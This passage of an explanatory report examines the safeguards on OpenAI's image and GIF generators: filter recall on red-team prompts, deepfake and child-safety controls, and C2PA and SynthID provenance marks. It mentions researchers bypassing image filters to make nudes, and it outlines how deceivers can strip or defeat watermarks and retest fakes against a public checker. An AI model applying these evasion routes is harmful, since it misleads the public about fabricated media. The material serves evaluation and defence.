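Recall is measured only on the violating GIFs that the model makes, and the model can also respond to a harmful request with something harmless. A recall of 77.7% therefore doesn't mean that 22.3% of harmful requests succeed.

The two modes of Images 2.0 illustrate the difference. OpenAI tested both with prompts that it had written to produce forbidden pictures:

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
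|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Recall | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violating pictures missed | 27 | 58 |
| Missed, as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

The filters caught a clearly smaller share of violations in thinking mode, but the user would have seen a harmful picture about equally often in either mode. OpenAI had trained the thinking model to turn harmful requests into safe pictures, so the filters had fewer violations to catch.

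By the same calculation, if 22% of hostile prompts led to a violating GIF, as in the standard mode of 2.0, safeguards with 77.7% recall would let a harmful GIF through in about 4.9% of attempts. If 6.7% did, as in thinking mode, the figure would be about 1.5%.

Ordinary users rarely write prompts like these, and the number of harmful GIFs the filters miss depends on how common violations are as well as on recall. If people made a million GIFs a day and one in 10,000 broke the rules, the filters would miss about 22 a day. If one in 1,000 broke the rules, they would miss about 223 with the same recall. At the scale of OpenAI's tools, even a very rare kind of violation can produce many cases.

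Recall also doesn't count the harmless GIFs that filters block, so a filter that blocked every GIF would have 100% recall. In the first example above, a filter that wrongly blocked 1% of harmless GIFs would block about 10,000 of them a day while catching 78 harmful ones. Its precision, the share of blocked GIFs that actually break the rules, would be below 1%.

Developers had complained about wrongly blocked pictures before the GIF maker existed. In *API Issue*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer using GPT-Image-2 requested six images on the low moderation setting. The safety system rejected the request, although the developer says the same kind of request always succeeded in ChatGPT. One complaint can't show how common the problem is, but an app whose customers pay for GIFs should plan for refusals.

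The result also depends on how items are labeled as violations. For Images 2.0, OpenAI had an automated grader judge each picture ten times and used the consensus. A grader for GIFs has to interpret motion too. If it misses that the election worker is stealing a ballot, the GIF won't count as a violation, so measured recall won't fall when the filter misses it too and could be higher than the true recall.

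A recall of about 78% has a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points either way if measured on 100 violating GIFs, and less than three if measured on 1,000.

### How the result compares with still pictures

OpenAI reported that, for Images 2.5, Sunburst produced a safe picture for 77.0% of hostile prompts, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and the remaining 1.09% would have given the user an unsafe picture. Excluding the prompts that produced safe pictures, the safeguards stopped about 95% of unsafe attempts (21.9 out of 22.99). The table gives this rate for each category, along with the unsafe share for Flare.

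| Category | Sunburst: blocked | Sunburst: unsafe picture shown | Sunburst: unsafe attempts stopped | Flare: unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% | 1.04% |
| Hate | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 15.4% | 0.00% | 100% | 0.00% |
| Self-harm | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95% | 1.13% |
| Political | 9.2% | 0.35% | 96% | 0.71% |
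| Abuse | 25.4% | 1.69% | 94% | 2.54% |
| Wrongdoing | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% | 3.27% |
| Other | 23.9% | 1.64% | 94% | 1.53% |
| All | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95% | 1.41% |

The safeguards had a perfect score on extremism, did next best on sexual content, and did worst on violent and nonviolent wrongdoing. One likely reason for the gap between sexual content and wrongdoing is that nudity is visible in the picture, while a forged receipt looks much like a real one. A harmful GIF made of harmless frames is similarly hard to catch, because the filter has to identify what the picture is for or what is happening in it.

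Some of these results rest on very few prompts. The percentages for extremism are consistent with a set of 39 prompts. Even with no failures in 39 attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as 7%. The figures for wrongdoing are consistent with 245 prompts, with seven unsafe pictures from Sunburst, eight from Flare and six from Images 2.0. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the 2.5 models and 2.0 in how often they would have shown an unsafe picture. It also warns that its automated labels may contain errors and that the findings apply to a fixed set of prompts.

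The 95% for stills and the 77.7% for GIFs are only roughly comparable, partly because the tests used different prompts. GIF prompts have to describe movement, and the mix of categories also affects the overall figure. Sunburst's safeguards stopped only 78% of unsafe attempts in the wrongdoing category, so a test with many such prompts would give a low overall figure even for stills.

The definitions differ too. OpenAI's 2.5 test counts a prompt as blocked even if the safeguards refused it before the model drew anything. Some of those prompts might have led to harmless pictures, which recall would exclude. The 95% may therefore overstate recall. The 96.1% and 87.5% for Images 2.0 do measure recall, so they are closer in definition to the GIF result, although they come from an older model.

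The safeguards do worse on GIFs in all three comparisons. They missed 22.3% of violating GIFs, compared with 3.9% of violating still images in the standard mode of Images 2.0 and 12.5% in its thinking mode. Different prompts could explain part of the gap, but some of it is probably because motion is difficult to judge.

A fixed set of prompts also can't show how well the filters work against people who keep looking for new ways around them. According to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026), outside researchers reported in October 2026 that people could bypass OpenAI's and Google's image filters, and neither company had yet detailed its planned response. That report came out three weeks before Images 2.6, so it doesn't show whether the new version has the same weakness.

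### Real people

A Legal Service India article notes that OpenAI forbids users to change a person's image without consent, but criticizes OpenAI and Google for acting mostly after the harm has occurred. The rule is hard to enforce in advance because ChatGPT can't verify whether the person in a photo agreed. For example, a woman and her former partner may send identical requests to animate the same holiday photo of her.

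The risk has grown as the images have become more realistic. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) already covered a generator that could transform uploaded pictures. In the system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5, OpenAI warned that, without safeguards, greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes, including political and sexual ones. Animation adds to the risk because it can show a real person doing something. For example, a still of a politician beside a burning flag doesn't show who lit it, but a GIF can falsely show the politician setting it on fire.

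OpenAI doesn't block every request that names a public figure, as the GIF of Elon Musk dancing shows. A joke dance and a faked crime both depict a real person without permission, so the filters have to account for both who is in the GIF and how it would affect that person's reputation or privacy.

Tests by the Guardian show that companies can set different limits on image edits. After a French member of parliament posted a picture of a real Muslim woman altered to remove her hijab, the newspaper asked several chatbots to make a similar edit to an AI-generated picture. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok removed the hijab, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026). Google's Gemini at first refused, saying it could not alter someone's appearance without consent. Anthropic's Claude, which has no image editor, said it would not make such an edit. OpenAI declined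 to comment.

The woman in the test picture didn't exist, so ChatGPT didn't violate anyone's consent. But a realistic AI-generated portrait can look just like a photo, so a system may have to treat both alike to protect real people. The test also suggests a gap in filters that focus on nudity, since uncovered hair is unremarkable in most pictures but can be a serious violation for the woman shown.

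### Well-known characters

The main concerns with cartoon characters are copyright and trademark. None of the named categories in OpenAI's 2.5 safety test covers copying a protected character, so a good result on that test is weak evidence that ChatGPT will refuse to animate one. The "other" category includes religious figures and compromising depictions of real people.

ChatGPT may agree to make a GIF that the user isn't allowed to publish. The planned Disney license, for example, collapsed along with Sora. A bakery can animate its own owl without asking anyone, but it should get the rights holder's permission before using a famous cartoon character in an advertisement.

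Parody and private jokes can be harder to judge, and the law differs between countries. A filter can't decide these cases just by recognizing a character, because the same GIF may be lawful commentary in one setting and an unlicensed advertisement in another.

### Children and the new abuse classifier

The rule on minors has no exceptions for consent or artistic purpose. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* tells developers never to use the company's services to "exploit, endanger, or sexualize anyone under the age of 18", and advises them to consider possible abuse from the earliest stage, especially if their product includes image editing, uploads or messaging. For an app that makes GIFs, one sensible precaution is to show human moderators the whole loop, because a thumbnail usually contains only the first frame.

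OpenAI looks for known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) with hash matching, which turns a file into a digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of images that specialists have already identified. Hash matching works well for copies but can't recognize a newly generated image. For new material, OpenAI has run uploads through a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organization. OpenAI's child safety team reports the cases it finds.

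In *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, OpenAI announced its own classifier for child sexual abuse material on 16 November 2026, twelve days after it released Images 2.6. The company built the classifier with the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. It scores unfamiliar images, including AI-generated ones, to guide human reviewers. According to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026), selected partner companies can use it for free.

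In early tests, the classifier flagged 48% fewer images while catching about the same number of abusive ones, so a flagged image was twice as likely to be abusive. For example, if an older system flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still catch 100, raising the abusive share from 10% to 19%.

The gain is therefore in precision, and AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026) rightly warns against reading the figure as 48% more detections. The gain still matters because reviewers look at fewer innocent family photos and can reach the real cases sooner. AiSeek attributes the figure to OpenAI's evaluation of images uploaded to ChatGPT, while Technopolis News attributes it to tests with partners. Neither describes a test on animations, so the result doesn't show how well the classifier would handle a GIF whose frames look harmless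 individually.

Outside experts have long had little data for comparing such tools. Tech Policy Press counts fewer than five commercially available classifiers for new CSAM and argues that their makers should publish model cards with performance data. Providers face legal hurdles because the test material is illegal to possess, and they have few customers who could demand better documentation. The model card from OpenAI (2026) provides some of this documentation, with sections on performance across demographic groups and on known limitations.

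OpenAI introduced new penalties in ChatGPT on the same day. Users who try to get material that sexualizes children now see a warning that directs them to specialist help, and ChatGPT suspends their accounts for 24 hours. Technopolis News reports that repeat offenders risk losing their accounts permanently.

### Biological and cyber risks

An image generator can also cause harm by giving accurate instructions, for example in a labeled diagram. OpenAI tested Images 2.0 with prompts for pictures that could help a novice make dangerous substances such as biological toxins, and a bioweapons expert reviewed the results. The expert judged a few pictures accurate enough that they might help, so OpenAI applied the safeguards it would use for a model with high capability in biology.

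For the 2.5 models, OpenAI adapted its tests for language models. Each model had to draw a picture containing its written reasoning and a final answer, and OpenAI graded only the answer. Neither Sunburst nor Flare reached the company's "High" threshold for biological or cyber capability, but OpenAI kept the stricter biology safeguards as a precaution. The cyber test was new, since OpenAI had reasoned with 2.0 that a model that can't write and run code poses no meaningful cyber risk.

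A safety model checks uploaded and generated pictures against a biology policy and stops the request if it detects a violation. OpenAI tested the 2.0 version of this filter on 772 relevant images and reported recall and precision comparable to those of its text filters, but gave neither figure. The company also uses AI models and human reviewers to look for patterns of misuse across conversations, and it sometimes suspends accounts.

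Animation probably adds less risk here than for deepfakes. A GIF could show a procedure one step at a time, but a still diagram can show the same steps and is easier to read. The filter still has to check all the frames together, because a single step may look like ordinary laboratory work.

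## Can a GIF be traced back to ChatGPT?

Anyone with the original file should be able to trace a GIF back to OpenAI's tools, but this gets much harder once a messaging app has converted it to video. OpenAI marks GIFs with C2PA metadata, a signed record attached to the file, and SynthID, an invisible watermark in the pixels. According to OpenAI, neither mark contains the prompt or any details about the user, so a successful check identifies the company but not the person who made the GIF.

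### The signed record

C2PA stands for the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that publishes an open standard for recording where a file came from. Camera makers and news organizations use the standard too, so a C2PA record doesn't by itself mean a picture came from AI. In 2024, OpenAI began adding these records to pictures from Dall-E 3.

The record, or manifest, shows which tool made the file and when. It also contains a digital fingerprint of the file's contents, and OpenAI signs the whole record with a secret key. To check a GIF, software recalculates the fingerprint and tests the signature with OpenAI's public certificate. The fingerprints won't match if somebody has edited a frame since the signing, and the signature test will fail if somebody has forged a record in OpenAI's name.

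C2PA's technical standard, *Content Credentials*, specifies where the record goes in each format. In a GIF, it goes before the first frame, split into pieces of up to 255 bytes, in a block labeled "C2PA_GIF". This is the same type of block that GIFs use for their loop setting. Each file has only one C2PA block, which covers the whole animation, so a frame that someone saves separately has no record of its own.

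The record is easy to lose because the GIF plays just as well without it. A program that opens the file and saves a new copy can leave the block out, and a screenshot copies only what is on the screen. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) also mentions uploads, downloads, resizing and file format changes as ways to lose it.

### The watermark

Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark changes pixels too slightly for people to see, but a matching detector can find the changes. Copying the picture also copies the watermark. OpenAI announced SynthID for images on 19 May 2026, four weeks after Images 2.0 came out, so pictures from those first weeks may have only the signed record.

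An invisible watermark is hard to preserve in a GIF because of the format's 256-color limit. Suppose the watermark raises the blue value of a patch of sky from 200 to 202. If the nearest color in the GIF's palette has a blue value of 204, the patch comes out at 204 with or without the watermark, and that part of the signal disappears. The scattered dots that imitate missing shades can also hide the signal by adding noise. But a watermark that covers the whole picture can still be detectable after losing some parts, and several frames may give the detector several chances to find it.

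OpenAI doesn't say whether it watermarks each frame separately, or whether it does so before or after reducing the colors. Its help page describes SynthID as designed to withstand common changes such as light edits, cropping and screenshots, but also lists screenshots among the changes that may make a signal harder to detect. OpenAI also warns that heavy cropping or compression can make the watermark undetectable. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID to make AI-generated images easier* says the watermark is also designed to persist through resizing and compression.

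These design aims don't show how often the watermark survives. OpenAI has published detection rates for its separate text watermark, which range from 42.2% in Romanian to 69.0% in Spanish when the detector wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts. OpenAI's help page gives no comparable figure for images, including GIFs with a reduced palette.

### GIFs are on the list, but SVGs are not

OpenAI's help page lists GIF, along with PNG, JPEG and WebP, as an image format that carries both marks. OpenAI's checking service accepts the same four formats, according to its developer guide, *Content provenance*. An earlier version of the guide listed all of them except GIF, so OpenAI added GIFs to the service later.

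SVG is missing from both lists. OpenAI also says more broadly that images from ChatGPT, Codex and the API include both marks, which taken literally would cover SVGs. But the company warns that coverage can vary by file type, so the lists are a better guide. It is safest to assume that an SVG has neither mark.

The C2PA standard allows a signed record in an SVG. Because an SVG is text, software must first encode the record as text, which makes it about a third longer. A 10,000-byte record would become roughly 13,300 characters, almost a hundred times the length of a very simple logo's code. C2PA prefers to keep the record in a separate file or store. *c2pa 0.85.2* on docs.rs shows that an open-source library already has code for SVG files, so OpenAI could add signed records without inventing a method.

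SynthID is less suited to SVGs because it works on pixels. Even if the API's reference picture has a watermark, the SVG's simplified curves and flat colors would probably not preserve it. Developers can look for an embedded C2PA record by opening the SVG in a text editor and searching for "c2pa:manifest". A match would show only that the file contains a record, and they would still need C2PA software to check the signature.

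### From ChatGPT to a group chat

Suppose the bakery's owner makes a GIF of Pip the owl waving and sends it to a customer through a messaging app. Many apps convert GIFs to video, often MP4, because the files are smaller. The table shows what should happen to each mark along the way.

| Step | Signed record | Watermark | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner downloads the GIF from ChatGPT | Present | Present | Upload the GIF to OpenAI's checking page |
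| The owner sends an exact copy as a file | Present | Present | Upload the GIF as before |
| The app converts the GIF to MP4 | Probably gone | May survive | Save a frame as a picture and upload that |
| The customer takes a screenshot of the video | Gone | May survive, but weaker | Upload the screenshot |

The signed record would not be valid for the MP4 even if the app copied it unchanged, because the record's fingerprint was made from the GIF's data. MP4 files also store C2PA records in a different kind of container. An app could write and sign a new C2PA record naming the GIF as the MP4's source, but only if its developer had built in that feature.

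The watermark is more likely to survive because the frames still look much the same. But video compression discards fine detail, and the GIF's limited palette may already have weakened the signal.

OpenAI's public checking page accepts images, audio files and PDFs, but not video, so the customer has to extract a frame. Saving the frame at full size in a video player is preferable to taking a screenshot, which may shrink or crop it. Trying several frames can help because compression may have damaged some less than others. Asking the owner for the original GIF is better still, as it is the only way to check both marks.

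Google has offered a SynthID check in its Gemini app since late 2025. Google built the check to identify output from its own models, so a negative result doesn't rule out ChatGPT.

Uploading the picture to ChatGPT and asking where it came from is a poor test, because ChatGPT may receive a copy stripped of its C2PA data. *Are C2PA metadata chunks intentionally stripped from images uploaded to ChatGPT?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes a user trying this with a PNG made by OpenAI's tools. The checking page found both marks in the original, but inside the chat only the file's basic parts seemed to remain, without the C2PA data. This is one user's experience, and it relies partly on ChatGPT's own description of the file.

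### What a positive or negative result means

Developers can run the same checks through OpenAI's Content Provenance API, which is free within usage limits and accepts files of up to 50 MiB. It reports the two marks separately, because finding one doesn't mean the other will be detected. One of OpenAI's sample results shows a picture with a trusted C2PA record and no detectable watermark.

The API labels a C2PA record as trusted, valid, invalid or not present. Under the standard, a valid record is intact, and a trusted one also comes from a signer on a recognized list. An invalid record has failed a check, perhaps because someone changed the file after signing, and OpenAI warns developers not to rely on it. A photo from a news agency's camera can have a valid record and still get "not detected", because the API checks only for OpenAI's own AI-generation records.

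If the tool finds a mark, OpenAI's software probably processed the picture, but AI didn't necessarily create it. If someone uploads a genuine photo of a protest and asks ChatGPT to remove a lamppost, the edited photo can carry the same watermark as an AI-generated picture of a protest that never happened. According to OpenAI's current help page, the watermark doesn't show how much of a picture AI generated or changed. OpenAI previously said a positive result meant that its tools had generated or exported the content, but now uses the more accurate word "processed".

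A negative result proves much less than a positive one. The picture could have come from a camera, another company's model, or ChatGPT if an app later damaged both marks. Some customers use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, where watermark coverage varies by model.

### People who mean to deceive

These marks can fail in the cases that matter most, when someone wants to pass off a fake GIF as real. That person can remove the signed record with a screenshot, then crop, blur or compress the picture until the watermark is undetectable. They can also use a model that adds no marks. Suppose 40 out of 100 deceptive GIFs come from ChatGPT, and half of those keep a readable watermark. OpenAI's checker would identify 20 and find nothing in the other 80.

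A public checker can even help someone trying to deceive people, because they can edit and retest a picture until the result is negative. OpenAI forbids developers from using the API this way and limits how many checks they can run. The limits slow this down, but someone with a single important fake may need only a few attempts.

The marks can also be used to discredit real evidence. A politician caught on camera could have an aide use ChatGPT to make a tiny edit to the most damaging frame, circulate the edited copy, and claim that its watermark proves the whole scene is fake. A checker would correctly report that OpenAI's software had processed the copy. Only the original footage, ideally with a signed record from the camera, would settle whether the scene was real.

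OpenAI replies that "no single provenance technique is enough on its own" and that each mark makes up for the other's weaknesses. A second mark can help against accidental damage. If the signed record survived 30% of ordinary sharing and the watermark survived 80%, and the losses were independent, at least one mark would survive 86% of the time. But after a conversion to video that removes every signed record, the figure can't exceed the watermark's 80%. A second mark adds much less protection against a deliberate attacker, who will target both.

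The marks are still useful because many misleading images spread without any attempt to hide their origin. For example, a stranger may repost a joke GIF without saying it is a joke, and thousands of people may take it seriously. A newsroom that finds a watermark in the GIF can quickly establish that it went through OpenAI's software. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, and automatic marks are the only practical way to label them all.

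Users can also ask ChatGPT to add a visible label saying that a GIF is AI-made, as OpenAI's earlier help page suggested. The label would remain visible after the GIF is converted to video, and people could read it without a special tool. But it is optional, and someone trying to deceive people can crop it out.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can read. For a GIF made in ChatGPT, OpenAI has that duty, not the bakery. The Act has a separate disclosure rule for people who use AI to make deepfakes, which could apply to a realistic GIF of a real politician but is unlikely to apply to a cartoon owl. OpenAI tells its customers that its invisible marks don't replace any visible notice the law may require.

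OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which sets out ways to meet the marking duty. On 5 October 2026, the company announced that it was extending its marks to text in the EU to comply with the Act. OpenAI's guidance doesn't give the start date for Article 50 or any transition period for existing products, so businesses should check both in the current text of the Act.

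It's less clear whether SVGs need a watermark. According to OpenAI, the code of practice doesn't require watermarks in code snippets, and an SVG is a picture written as code. But that exemption is part of the rules for text, so it may not cover SVG logos that a company generates for European customers. The company could add its own signed C2PA record to each SVG, since C2PA already supports the format.
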